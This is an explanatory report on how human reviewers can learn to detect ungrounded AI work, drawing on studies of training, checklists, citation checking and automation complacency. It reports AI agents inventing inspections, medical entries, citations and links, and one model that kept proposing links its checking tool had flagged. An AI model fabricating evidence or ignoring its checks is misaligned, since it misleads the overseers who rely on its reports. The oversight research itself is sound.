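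Omissions are also common in AI-written consultation notes. In a second study, Biro and Ratwani's team found 127 errors in 44 draft notes from scripted consultations, and omissions were the most frequent kind. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider health care, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to catch. Human checking can still work well on other errors. The same paper cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. A misheard word may be easier to catch than an omission because it is on the page and often makes no sense there.

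*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the medical study closest to ungrounded work. Six emergency doctors edited AI-drafted discharge notes for 50 past cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the doctors removed the entry, and the least experienced one left it in.

Unusually, these doctors had each written notes on the same 50 cases by hand before seeing any drafts, so they had already worked through the evidence that could expose the invented entry. With only one such entry and six doctors, the study can't show whether the error was caught because of that preparation or because of their experience.

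Editing can also make a draft worse. Three other emergency doctors, who did not know which notes had been edited, scored the original drafts higher for correctness than the edited versions (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5). The difference was tiny, and the three agreed only loosely about correctness, but reviewers should still check their own edits.

Working through each case first would also use up the time that the AI saved. The doctors took a median of 69.5 seconds to write a note by hand and 32 seconds to edit a draft, so doing both would take longer than working without AI.

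## Teaching people to notice missing grounding

Few reviewers have time to do as the emergency doctors did and work through every case themselves before they read an AI draft. It would take less time to teach reviewers what to look for, as the neonatal unit did using cues from its own nurses.

Trainers have three main ways to pass on tacit cues. They can name the cues and show examples. They can take trainees through a realistic scenario and let them compare their reasoning with an expert's. Or they can have trainees make hundreds of quick judgements and tell them each time whether they were right. Researchers have tested all three on people such as pilots, soldiers and students reading X-rays, but not on reviewers of AI agents' reports.

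Training can also seem to work when it has only made people more suspicious. To rule this out, a test has to include sound work as well as bad. It should also use cases the trainees have not seen, and ideally be repeated weeks later.

### Naming the cues: weather training for pilots

Pilots not qualified to fly by instruments must stay in weather clear enough to see where they are going. Some fly into cloud anyway, and the resulting accidents are often fatal. WeatherWise is a short computer course meant to help pilots recognise worsening weather in time to turn back.

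*The Effects of Weather Recognition Training on General Aviation Pilot Situation Assessment* (Kim, 2011) describes a weather recognition course for pilots. Pilots first judge whether the weather in a series of pictures is good enough for visual flight. They get a total score but no list of their mistakes, so they learn only that the judgement is harder than they thought. They are then taught the cues, including the height, colour and density of the cloud, the visibility, rain showers and the clearance above the ground. They look for these cues in more pictures and find out which were present. Finally, they watch video clips of a flight in five stages and choose when to turn away and where to land.

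*Weatherwise* (Wiggins and O'Hare, 2003) evaluated the course with 66 pilots in two groups. Trained pilots reported using the cues more, and there was some evidence that they made more timely weather decisions. Kim adds that all the pilots had flown fewer than 150 cross-country hours, so the result applies mainly to beginners.

Kim ran a separate test with 40 pilots. Half took the course and half watched a video about fatigue. Each pilot then flew a simulated route of 132 nautical miles on which the weather steadily worsened. The trained pilots flew an average of 26.6 nautical miles into bad weather, compared with 41.3 for the others. They also estimated cloud height more accurately, but not visibility.

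Because the weather got worse on every flight, turning back early was always a good idea. A pilot who had become nervous about all weather would have done as well as one who had learned to read it. The pilots' better estimates of cloud height suggest that they learned something about weather, but those estimates are only one of several measures.

A third test did include good weather. Sawyer and Shappell (2009), in *Eye Tracking Analysis of the Effects of Experience and Training*, asked 60 people, from non-pilots to experienced pilots, whether various scenes allowed visual flight. After WeatherWise training, every group was more inclined to say no, but no group was more accurate. In another study by Sawyer and Shappell, after training, 20 people looked sooner at the critical features of the weather. So training can teach people where to look without improving their judgment of what they see.

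The extra caution may still save lives, because an unnecessary diversion does far less harm than a crash. It is less useful to an insurer if most of its reports are grounded and each false alarm means another phone call. None of these tests shows whether the effect lasted, and Kim recommends studying this.

### A half-hour course for intelligence analysts

In the most relevant recent test of naming cues, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues trained 32 US government analysts to tell real photographs from AI-generated images (*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, June 2026).

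In a 30-minute online session, an expert showed the analysts 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. The expert pointed out five categories of artefact, meaning flaws that image generators tend to leave:

- **Anatomical:** impossible hands, teeth or bodies.
- **Stylistic:** waxy skin or an overly cinematic look.
- **Functional:** objects that could not work, or garbled lettering.
- **Physical:** shadows, reflections or perspective that do not agree.
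- **Sociocultural:** scenes that do not fit their time or place.

The real images also contained flaws, such as marks left by file compression, to teach the analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is AI-generated. The expert warned them not to rely too much on any single cue.

Each analyst judged 40 images before the session and 40 different ones afterwards. The researchers had divided the images into two sets. One group of analysts saw set A before training and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. This makes it possible to compare scores on the same images with and without training, although the scores come from different people. The regression results in the paper imply these figures:

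| Images | AI-generated images correctly called AI | Real images wrongly called AI | All images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, before training | 78% | 33% | 72% |
| Set A, after training | 87% | 29% | 78% |
| Set B, before training | 77% | 39% | 68% |
| Set B, after training | 84% | 37% | 73% |

Accuracy rose by an average of about 5.5 percentage points across the two sets. Analysts' detection rate for AI-generated images rose by about 8 points, and their false-alarm rate on real images fell by about 3 points.

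Kamali and colleagues report larger figures in their summary, a 9-point gain in accuracy driven by a 14.2-point fall in false alarms. These figures come from a regression term that does not measure the effect of training in this design. The term adds the two scores for set A and subtracts the two scores for set B, so it mostly reflects how much easier set A was and could have been 9 points even if the training had no effect.

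Their separate analysis of sensitivity avoids this problem. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The criterion moved by 0.12 towards calling images AI-generated, which could easily be chance. So the analysts became better at telling the two kinds of image apart, and did not simply become more suspicious.

The practical gain was modest. If one image in five were AI-generated, the chance that an image flagged by an analyst was AI-generated would rise from about 35% to 39%.

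Almost all the images in the second test were new to the analysts. Five had appeared in the training, but the improvement in the regression result, which the paper reports alongside sensitivity, remained when those five were left out. That regression result still has the flaw just described.

Five images out of 97 are too few to explain much of the gain. The training and test images came from the same 2024 generation of systems, so the study does not show whether the skill carries over to images from newer systems. Kamali and colleagues also did not retest the analysts later.

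In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five short lessons on 1,112 people. Visual examples of the flaws raised detection of AI-generated images by 13 points, and written descriptions raised it by 7.5. Neither lesson made people more suspicious of real images, but the improvements had disappeared two weeks later.

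Both studies test whether people recognise AI-generated images, not whether they notice missing grounding. If the flood-risk report included a genuine photograph of a different office, an analyst could correctly judge the photograph to be real without noticing that the inspection never happened. Still, the studies suggest that a short lesson with many examples can improve people's judgement, at least for a while, when the cues are visible in the material.

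### Comparing reasons with a panel of experts

Reviewers need to judge which cues matter in a particular case, and a list of cues does not teach them to do this. ShadowBox is meant to teach that kind of judgement. Neil Hintze of the New York City Fire Department devised the method to prepare firefighters for unusual emergencies. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, they rank a few options and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and record what the experts noticed that they had missed. The experts rank the options and give their reasons once, in advance, and need not attend the training.

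An exercise for reviewers of AI work could use the flood-risk report. In this invented version, the trainee plays an underwriter who must decide by the end of the day whether to insure the office. She has the report but not the agent's log, and has time to make one request. She ranks four options:

- ask the river authority to confirm the 4.10 m peak
- ask for the survey behind the floor height
- ask for the inspector's name and photographs
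- ask whether the flood map is current

The trainee puts the river level first because it is the most precise figure in the report. Most of the panel put the survey first, because the "low" rating depends on the floor height and a real survey would give a reference level. One expert would ask about the inspector first, because an invented visit would cast doubt on everything else. The trainee sees this view too. She writes that she chose the figure that was easiest to check, while the experts asked which figures the conclusion depended on.

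The scenario then continues:

| What happens next | Question | Trainee's first choice | Panel's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent replies that the height came from "building records" | What would make the figure believable? | A fuller explanation from the agent | The record itself |
| A photograph arrives showing a level entrance | What needs to change in the report? | The floor height | The floor height and the overall rating |

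The questions ask what to check and what follows from it, rather than whether to accept the report. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) gives a reason for this. When child-protection workers were asked which action to take, they tried to follow the official guidelines. Asking them which cues to watch revealed a much sharper difference between the highly skilled workers and the rest.

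An exercise on agents' work could also improve on the original ShadowBox method, in which the panel gives only expert opinion. At the end, the trainer can open the agent's log and show which claims were grounded. Some scenarios should use grounded reports that look careless, so that trainees also learn when not to question a report.

### How well ShadowBox has worked

Klein and Borders describe three published evaluations of the method, all run by the people who developed it. In the first, Hintze gave 29 newly promoted fire lieutenants four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the 14 who had seen the expert panel's answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel, compared with 73.6 for the 15 who had not. Hintze did not adjust for differences in the two groups' starting scores.

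Klein and Borders, who both worked for ShadowBox LLC, then tested the method on about 60 Marines. The scenarios involved encounters with civilians, such as calming a crowd that Marines had accidentally fired into. In the group that received feedback, the share of first choices matching the panel's rose from 46% in the first scenario to 59% in the fourth. The group without feedback finished at 44%. Twenty of the 29 Marines with feedback improved, but eight got worse.

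In the last evaluation, 30 army lieutenants used tablets and took an average of 47 minutes. Their agreement with the panel rose from 48% to 58%. There was no comparison group, and everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, so the last scenario may just have been easier.

These scores measure agreement with the panel, so they depend on who was on it. Klein and Borders started with eight experts for the military scenarios but excluded five because their answers did not reflect the aim of gaining civilians' trust. The Marines may therefore have learned to choose whatever built trust, without reading each situation any better. The evaluations cannot distinguish this from a real gain in sensitivity. Reviewers could similarly learn that a panel usually favours asking for more evidence.

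The trainees had not seen any of the scenarios before, so the lessons carried over to new cases of the same kind. But nobody retested the trainees later, and Klein and Borders acknowledge that they do not know how agreement with a panel translates into performance on the job.

### Many quick judgements with feedback

Some cues are hard to put into words. Most people can tell a man's face from a woman's but would struggle to explain how. In *perceptual learning*, people get better at such distinctions through practice, often without being told a rule.

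In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) trained 60 people with no experience of reading X-rays. On each trial, trainees saw a normal chest X-ray next to one with a tumour and clicked on the one they thought was abnormal. A red frame showed the right answer. They then clicked where they thought the tumour was, and a second frame showed its true position. They did this 180 times a day for four days.

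In the tests, participants saw one image at a time and received no feedback. Training made them better at telling the images apart, not just more suspicious. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from about zero before training to about 0.9 to 1.0 afterwards on images they had never seen. At that level, someone who doesn't favour either answer is right a little over two-thirds of the time.

The researchers randomly assigned trainees to see either 30 pairs of images six times a day or 60 pairs three times a day. Both schedules worked about equally well on new images. The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain could have come from retaking the tests, though that is unlikely to explain a rise from pure guessing. The trainees did poorly on new images that showed only the tumour but well on those that included some of the surrounding tissue, so they had apparently learned how a tumour differs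 from its surroundings.

*Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* reports that sensitivity rose during training in nine trainees and fell in the other six. With only fifteen trainees, some of that split may be due to chance.

Feedback can also help people recognize AI-written text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of texts and tried to pick the AI-written one in each. Those who learned the answer after every pair became more accurate and better at judging their own accuracy. Many had started with mistaken ideas, such as expecting AI text to be stylistically rigid. Like the image studies, this one tested whether people could recognize AI authorship, not whether they could notice missing grounding.

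The method would be harder to apply to grounding, because missing support may not be visible in the text. Somebody would also have to check every example against its log to determine the right answer, since feedback on whether each claim was true would reward lucky guesses.

Reading an extract from a report also takes longer than looking at an image. Trainees in one study of hip X-rays needed less than three seconds per image, so they could judge more than a thousand in an hour. At a minute each, a thousand extracts would take almost 17 hours.

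### Can cues be taught without domain knowledge?

An insurer could train its underwriters in an afternoon to notice missing grounding if people can learn the cues without knowing the field, but it needs surveyors if the cues depend on that knowledge. Researchers have evidence for both views.

*Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* (Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues, 2017) offers the best case for teaching cues alone. The researchers trained university students who knew nothing about reading X-rays. The students said whether each hip was fractured, and when they were wrong, the computer showed them the image again with any fracture marked. Nobody taught them anatomy or rules. The researchers estimated that the five best students in a group would match qualified radiologists on new images after 1,121 training images, or about 52 minutes.

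The analysts' results support the same conclusion. Before training, the analysts were no better at spotting AI-generated images than members of the public in earlier research. Those with no experience of digital forensics gained 9.2 points from the session, while those with more than a year of experience gained 2.0. The inexperienced analysts had started about 11 points behind, so the session closed much of the gap. But each group had only about ten people.

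But the hip study also supports the other side. Even after 1,280 images, the average student never reached the level of doctors in their first two years of radiology training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors' conceptual training may partly explain this. The task was also narrower than a radiologist's job, which includes noticing problems that nobody has asked about. It involved a single bone and two possible answers, and all the evidence was in the picture.

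Studies of expertise in broader tasks give knowledge a larger role. ShadowBox Training concludes from its interviews with emergency clinicians that noticing subtle cues is one of six kinds of expertise behind a good diagnosis. Another is technical knowledge of how diseases develop, which lets clinicians anticipate what should happen next. Klein and Borders likewise write that training must cover the details of a job as well as a general way of looking at it. These conclusions come from interviews and experience with training, not from experiments that varied people's knowledge.

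Noticing ungrounded work probably takes both general questions and knowledge of the subject. Anyone can learn to ask who carried out an inspection, or which claims a conclusion depends on, but spotting an implausible floor height takes knowledge of buildings. Such knowledge should also reduce false alarms, because a surveyor knows which omissions are normal in a short report. An underwriter who has learned only that omissions are suspicious may flag them all.

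An experiment could measure how much general cues and domain knowledge each contribute. Researchers could trace the logs behind a set of flood reports and a set of reports from a field that neither surveyors nor underwriters know, then teach both groups the same general cues and test them on both sets. If the cues work without domain knowledge, both groups should improve on both sets. If the cues depend on domain knowledge, the surveyors should improve more than the underwriters on the flood reports but not on the others.

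## Turning expert cues into written checks

A written check can spread a cue with less effort than training. A surveyor may know from long experience to distrust an inspection report when no inspector can be identified, but an underwriter who has never read a survey can still follow an instruction to find out who visited the building. The instruction conveys only part of what the surveyor knows, so it must include the part that helps detect ungrounded work.

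### From a hunch to a check

Five steps lead from an expert's hunch to a check that other people can use. For the inspection in the flood-risk report, an insurer might work through them like this:

1. Elicit the cue. The surveyor says only that the inspection "feels thin". An interviewer asks what she expected to see, and she lists the inspector's name, damp-meter readings for each room and a note of any room that was locked.
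2. State an observable condition. Two underwriters could disagree about whether an inspection is thin, but not about whether the report says that somebody visited the building. That statement triggers the check.
3. Name the evidence to demand. A name in the report is not enough, because the agent can make one up. The underwriter has to ask the building's manager whether an inspector came on 12 March, using contact details from the insurer's own files.
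4. Set what happens on failure. If nobody came, the underwriter deletes the inspection, withdraws the "low" rating that depended on it and orders a visit. She may not simply ask the agent to fix the sentence, because it could write a more convincing one.
5. Test for misses and false alarms. The insurer tries the check on old reports whose logs it has already traced.

Suppose the insurer has 50 reports with invented inspections and 200 with real ones, and compares the phone call with a simpler check for a name:

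| Check | Invented inspections caught | Real inspections wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report name an inspector? | 10 of 50 | 30 of 200 |
| Does the manager confirm the visit? | 47 of 50 | 24 of 200 |

The check for a name is almost useless, since it flags 20% of the invented inspections and 15% of the real ones. The phone call is far better. It missed three invented inspections because the manager was thinking of a different surveyor's visit, so the underwriter should also ask who came. All 24 false alarms came from managers who never replied. The insurer should treat silence as a reason to look for other evidence, such as the inspector's invoice, and not as proof that nobody came.

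### An error inventory built with scholars

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) followed much of this process in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, which studied AI answers to questions about scientific papers. Their system searched the papers for relevant sentences and gave them to Mixtral, a small and now dated language model, with instructions to use only those sentences and to cite them.

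Two scientists on the team wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the system's answers. They and a model developer then labelled the errors described in the comments. Of the 49 labels, 20 came from both the scientists and the developer, 15 from the scientists alone and 14 from the developer alone. For an answer about tests of a microphone array, the developer noted missing detail, while the scientist also saw that the answer got the order of the tests wrong.

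The team grouped the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories, and turned most of them into an inventory of more than 30 questions:

| Category | Example of what the inventory asks |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Do parts of the answer contradict each other? |
| Hallucination | Are the authors, year, title and other details of each citation correct? |
| Incomplete answer | Does the answer leave out a major point from the paper? |
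| Misread question | Does the answer address a different question? |
| Poor synthesis | Is it clear which paper each claim comes from? |
| Formatting | Is the technical notation correct and consistent? |
| System failure | Nothing, because users would need to know how the system works |

Ten other scientists then tested the inventory. They worked in fields such as aeroacoustics and materials science, had 10 to 45 years of research experience, and were recruited through internal networks at NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. In a two-hour session, before seeing the inventory, they read the answers to their questions and said aloud what was wrong with them. They then assessed the answers again using the inventory's questions.

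| Error | Experts who noticed it unprompted | Experts who noticed it with the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Missing references or source materials | 2 | 3 |
| Invented numerical data | 1 | 0 |
| Missed main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |

The right-hand column appears to count only new discoveries, since it shows 0 for an error that all ten experts had already found. The figure of eight for citations is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text names only five of those experts.

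Even so, only one of these scientists set out to check the citations, although they compared the answers with their papers and were exacting about numbers, figures and equations. Another noticed a faulty citation because it got the expert's own name wrong. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts didn't check because they did not know that models often fabricate citations, and because checking takes time. Comparing a citation with the first page of a paper doesn't require decades of research experience. A written question seems to help most with errors that people can easily recognise but don't think to look for.

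The inventory added almost nothing on matters of scientific judgement, because the experts had already noticed most of the misinterpretations, missed points and disjointed answers before being asked about them. They also found three kinds of invention that the inventory did not cover: equations, technical content and claims about the wider field. One answer said that a diffractive optic, which bends light by diffraction, works through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". The expert knew how the component works and so rejected the answer. The experts also found the full inventory tiring.

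The design does not show how much the questions contributed. Everyone used the inventory on their second look, so some of the new discoveries may have come from rereading. A question about false citations also tells the reader that citations may be false, and a general warning might have worked as well. But rereading alone would probably have turned up more errors of other kinds too, which is some evidence that the specific question mattered. A stronger test would include a group that rereads without the inventory. It would also count how often experts objected to correct citations, which this study does not report.

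### Citations as the easiest case to automate

A program can check citation details without tiring, either by looking for suspicious features in the citation itself or by looking up the source.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested how well fabricated citations can be detected from the citation alone. Ten commercial models without web search produced 69,557 citations on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser searched for each one in three publication databases and labelled those without a close match as hallucinated. The unmatched citations listed fewer authors on average than the matched ones (1.81 against 2.07) and used "et al." less often (5% against 22%).

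The difference in the number of authors is too small to help a reader, but a program can combine it with other features. Naser trained a classifier on 27 features, including title length and publication year. Its AUC was 0.876, meaning that if it were given a random matched citation and a random unmatched one, it would rate the unmatched one as more suspicious 87.6% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the number of authors alone gave 0.58. On citations from models left out of its training, the classifier's average AUC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

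The labels are a serious weakness. By Naser's own account, 58.3% of the "hallucinated" citations were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold for a match. When a model with web search checked 75 near matches, it confirmed 71 as real. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to spot careless citations of real papers. Counting the near matches as real also lowers the estimated fabrication rates, which vary by model, from 11–57% to 9–24%. The study covered only small and mid-range models, and a newer model could defeat the classifier by adding a few plausible authors.

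Repetition across runs was a better sign that a paper existed. Of the citations a model gave in at least two of three runs, 88.9% had a match, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. But models probably repeat papers that appeared often in their training data, so repetition isn't evidence that an agent opened the paper for this report.

Looking up the source avoids most of this guesswork. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten models and agents had cited. Between 3% and 13%, depending on the system, led to no working page and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Most of these had probably never existed, although the archive is incomplete.

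The team then gave three models a tool that runs this check, so that they could correct their citations before answering. Without the tool, between 4.9% and 16.0% of links were broken. With it, Rao and colleagues report less than 1% for every model, although their breakdown of the final answers still classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented. The tool could not classify 10 to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors or required payment. When the researchers tried a sample of these in a real browser, most were live or accessible.

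A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the same check but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. About 7.5% of its final links were still bad. This is a failure at the fourth step of the route, because the model could ignore the result. An organisation could instead have a separate program block any report with a flagged link until a person has dealt with the link.

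Invented references still reach published papers even though anyone can look them up. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in papers submitted to arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review, get past its moderators. They also traced 2,241 papers with unmatched references from bioRxiv, a similar site for biology, to their published journal versions, where about 85% of the non-existent references remained. The problem appeared in journals at most levels of scientific impact, and rates were clearly lower only in the top tenth. ArXiv's moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, so these figures reflect the lack of a required lookup more than how well a lookup works.

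Looking up a reference may also become less reliable. Google Scholar lists a growing number of nonexistent works because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if several papers cited the same title, so their count of invented references leaves out any that have already spread this way. A check should therefore require the document itself or the publisher's record of it, not just a search result.

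### Why a real source may not support the claim

Suppose the flood report cites a real county drainage study to support the claim that the drains near the office can handle a severe storm. A lookup would confirm that the study exists, but the study might cover another district or a milder storm, or report only that the drains coped last winter. The agent might also have read only the study's title.

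This can happen even when the system has the right document. In the scholars' study, one answer gave the difference between a simulation and an experiment as up to 16%, while the paper gave differences of 1 to 14%. Checking that the cited paper existed would not have caught the error.

According to Zhao and colleagues, real sources that do not support the claim are more common than invented ones and harder to detect. A program can confirm that a source exists mainly by matching its title, but someone has to confirm that it supports the claim by comparing the two on every point that matters, such as the place, the quantity, the date and the strength of the conclusion.

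Part of this can still become a written check. The check could require the agent to quote the exact passage behind each claim that affects the conclusion. A program can search the document for that passage, which catches invented quotations. A person then compares the passage with the claim. An underwriter could see that a study covers the wrong district, but she might need an engineer to tell her whether the storm in the study was severe enough.

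### Prompts to examine an agent's plan

Reviewers can also apply a check to an agent's plan, which many of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had trusted as a record of the work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts could make people examine such plans more critically. In an online study, 214 participants each reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying meeting minutes. Three of the plans had a planted fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which the draft repeated.

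After a first look at the plan and draft, each participant had one of four experiences:

- The assumptions group chose a step and identified what the AI had taken for granted in it.
- The what-if group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both prompts.
- The control group simply clicked a button to proceed.

All of them then gave written feedback, which the researchers compared with the planted faults. In the main analysis, the assumptions group was the most accurate and the least likely to accept a faulty plan. It did significantly better than the what-if group on both measures. But its advantage over the control group could have been due to chance, so even this analysis does not show that the prompt was better than no prompt.

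An appendix makes the result harder to interpret. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy, 33%, compared with 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as consistent with the main analysis, although the order of the groups is reversed. The effect of faulty plans is reversed too, since people did worse on them in the main analysis but better in the appendix. One possible explanation is that the adjusted model swapped right and wrong answers, in which case the assumptions group would have scored 67% and the control group 48%. Ghosh and colleagues do not report such a swap, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the assumptions prompt helps.

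Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, but it did not make them significantly more accurate than the control group. An organisation that chose its checks by asking staff which ones they found helpful could therefore end up with checks that don't improve accuracy.

The planted faults were mostly errors of method rather than unsupported claims. In a separate set of 12 interviews, though, the assumptions prompt led one participant to notice that the AI seemed to rely on information that was not in the material supplied. The same prompt could help with the flood report. If the agent plans to "read the floor height from the building survey", one assumption is that a survey exists. An underwriter can ask for the survey before the agent starts work, but she still has to check afterwards that the agent read it.

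### The case against procedures

In *Streetlights and Shadows* (2009), Klein criticises heavy reliance on procedures. He accepts that they help people learn a task, remember steps after an interruption and coordinate with others. But he argues that they work best in stable, orderly situations. In complex ones, people need judgement to decide whether a procedure fits, when a step is complete and when to do something else. People who concentrate on following the steps may also stop thinking about the situation.

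The phone call about the inspection shows how a written check can miss context. If the insurer has asked only for a desk study, nobody needs to visit the building, and a rule that every report must include an inspection would flag good work. A surveyor would recognise the exception without being told. The insurer could add it to the rule, but each new exception makes the check longer and harder to use, and the scientists already found about 30 questions tiring.

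A checklist can also turn into box-ticking. An underwriter with 40 reports to clear may tick "inspection confirmed" because the report looks professional. Her manager then sees a completed form and trusts the report more, although nobody has checked it.

Another difficulty is that AI agents can produce whatever a form requires. If the insurer rejects reports without an inspector's name, developers may train or instruct an agent to supply one, and an invented name passes as easily as a real one. Writing a cue into a check that looks only at the report can therefore make the cue unreliable sooner.

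### What checklists have achieved, and where they failed

Hospitals offer the best-known evidence that written checks can work despite these problems. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes an effort in Michigan intensive-care units to reduce infections from catheters, which are tubes, placed in large veins. Staff used a checklist of simple precautions, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with an antiseptic. Except in emergencies, a colleague stopped any doctor who skipped one. Within three months, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero.

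*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study compared results before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist, without a separate control group, so other improvements may account for some of the benefit.

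A much larger study found little effect. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted the surgical checklists that the province required. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

One possible reason is that staff completed the forms without carrying out the checks. Levy and colleagues (*Implementing a surgical checklist*, 2012) watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed full compliance with the part of the checklist due before the first incision. Staff carried out an average of 4 of the 13 items in that part, and did not complete all 13 in any operation. The hospital's records were ungrounded because they reported steps that nobody had taken.

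These results answer part of Klein's objection. The doctors in Michigan already knew that they should wash their hands. The checklist reminded them of a step that was easy to skip, and a colleague could see whether they had done it, so it did not have to replace their judgement. Looking up a reference and ringing a building's manager are similar tasks. Deciding whether a drainage study supports a conclusion requires judgement, and a ticked box would mostly show that the checker felt satisfied.

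The Ontario and children's hospital studies also suggest that the evidence for each item should come from outside the form. An underwriter could record the name of the person she spoke to instead of ticking a box, and the insurer could ring a random sample of those people to confirm that she called. She should also be free to hold back a report for a reason not on the list. If the same reason keeps coming up and proves sound when the insurer traces the logs, the insurer can add it to the list.

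## How reliance on AI could weaken noticing

If a reason to hold back a report isn't on the list, an underwriter has to notice it herself. After a year of approving agents' reports, she may notice less than she used to. She may have lost skill through lack of practice, but she may also be bored, swayed by a conclusion she has already read, or sensibly spending less time on an agent that is usually right. The explanation matters because retraining would do little unless she had lost skill.

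| Route from reliance to a missed error | Is it a loss of skill? | What should restore detection |
|---|---|---|
| Less practice at producing the work | Yes | Renewed practice |
| Less feedback on her own judgement | Yes, or a skill she never gains | Practice on cases with known answers |
| Seeing the AI's answer first | No | Forming her own view before she sees it |
| Lower alertness after repeated success | No | A break, or a reason to expect trouble |
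| Errors being rare | No | Meeting errors more often |
| A rational choice to check less | No | Higher stakes, or news that the agent errs more often |

Where she has lost no skill, her detection should recover as soon as the conditions change.

### Less practice and less feedback

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators lose practice when industrial plants are automated. Engineers automated plants because they thought the operators were unreliable, then left those operators to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. Taking over can require more skill than normal running, because something has already gone wrong, but operators who only watch get no practice. Experienced operators can bring a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, but after only watching for long enough, they may make it swing back and forth around the target, as beginners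 do.

Relying on automation also weakens the knowledge people need to diagnose faults. According to Bainbridge, people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop diagnostic knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. She worried that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to step in, so their operators might need the most training.

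An underwriter who approves the agent's figure gets neither the practice nor the feedback that a surveyor gets from guessing a floor's height and then measuring it. Because practice and feedback usually disappear together, it is hard to tell which loss does more harm. Bainbridge argued from research on plant operators and did not measure how quickly either kind of skill fades.

Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents in a position paper and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, so they get worse at the judgements that supervision requires. Agents that keep asking for permission can also wear users down until they approve requests without paying attention.

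The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat people's approvals as a sign of good work and train the next system on them. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the next system will produce more work like that, which makes careful review less likely. Mitchell and colleagues do not test whether this happens.

They also consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions across many steps. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Some of their evidence that skills are already declining is self-reported, and one study they cite, on radiation oncology, shares an author with their paper.

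### Seeing the answer first

An AI's answer can change people's judgement long before they could lose any skill. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

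In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask for the AI's answer. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 30 to 76. The share who declined also fell, from 35% to 1%, when the AI's answer appeared automatically. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones raised the share who declined to only 7%, although it doubled the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%.

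The participants were members of the public answering film trivia, but "I don't know" is also the right answer when asked for the floor height in the flood-risk report. An underwriter who reads "0.45 m" before thinking about the question herself may never ask whether anyone knows the height.

Specialists can also be misled by wrong AI suggestions, and experience only partly protected them in one experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI suggestion in view. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't include ratings made without a suggestion, so part of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped.

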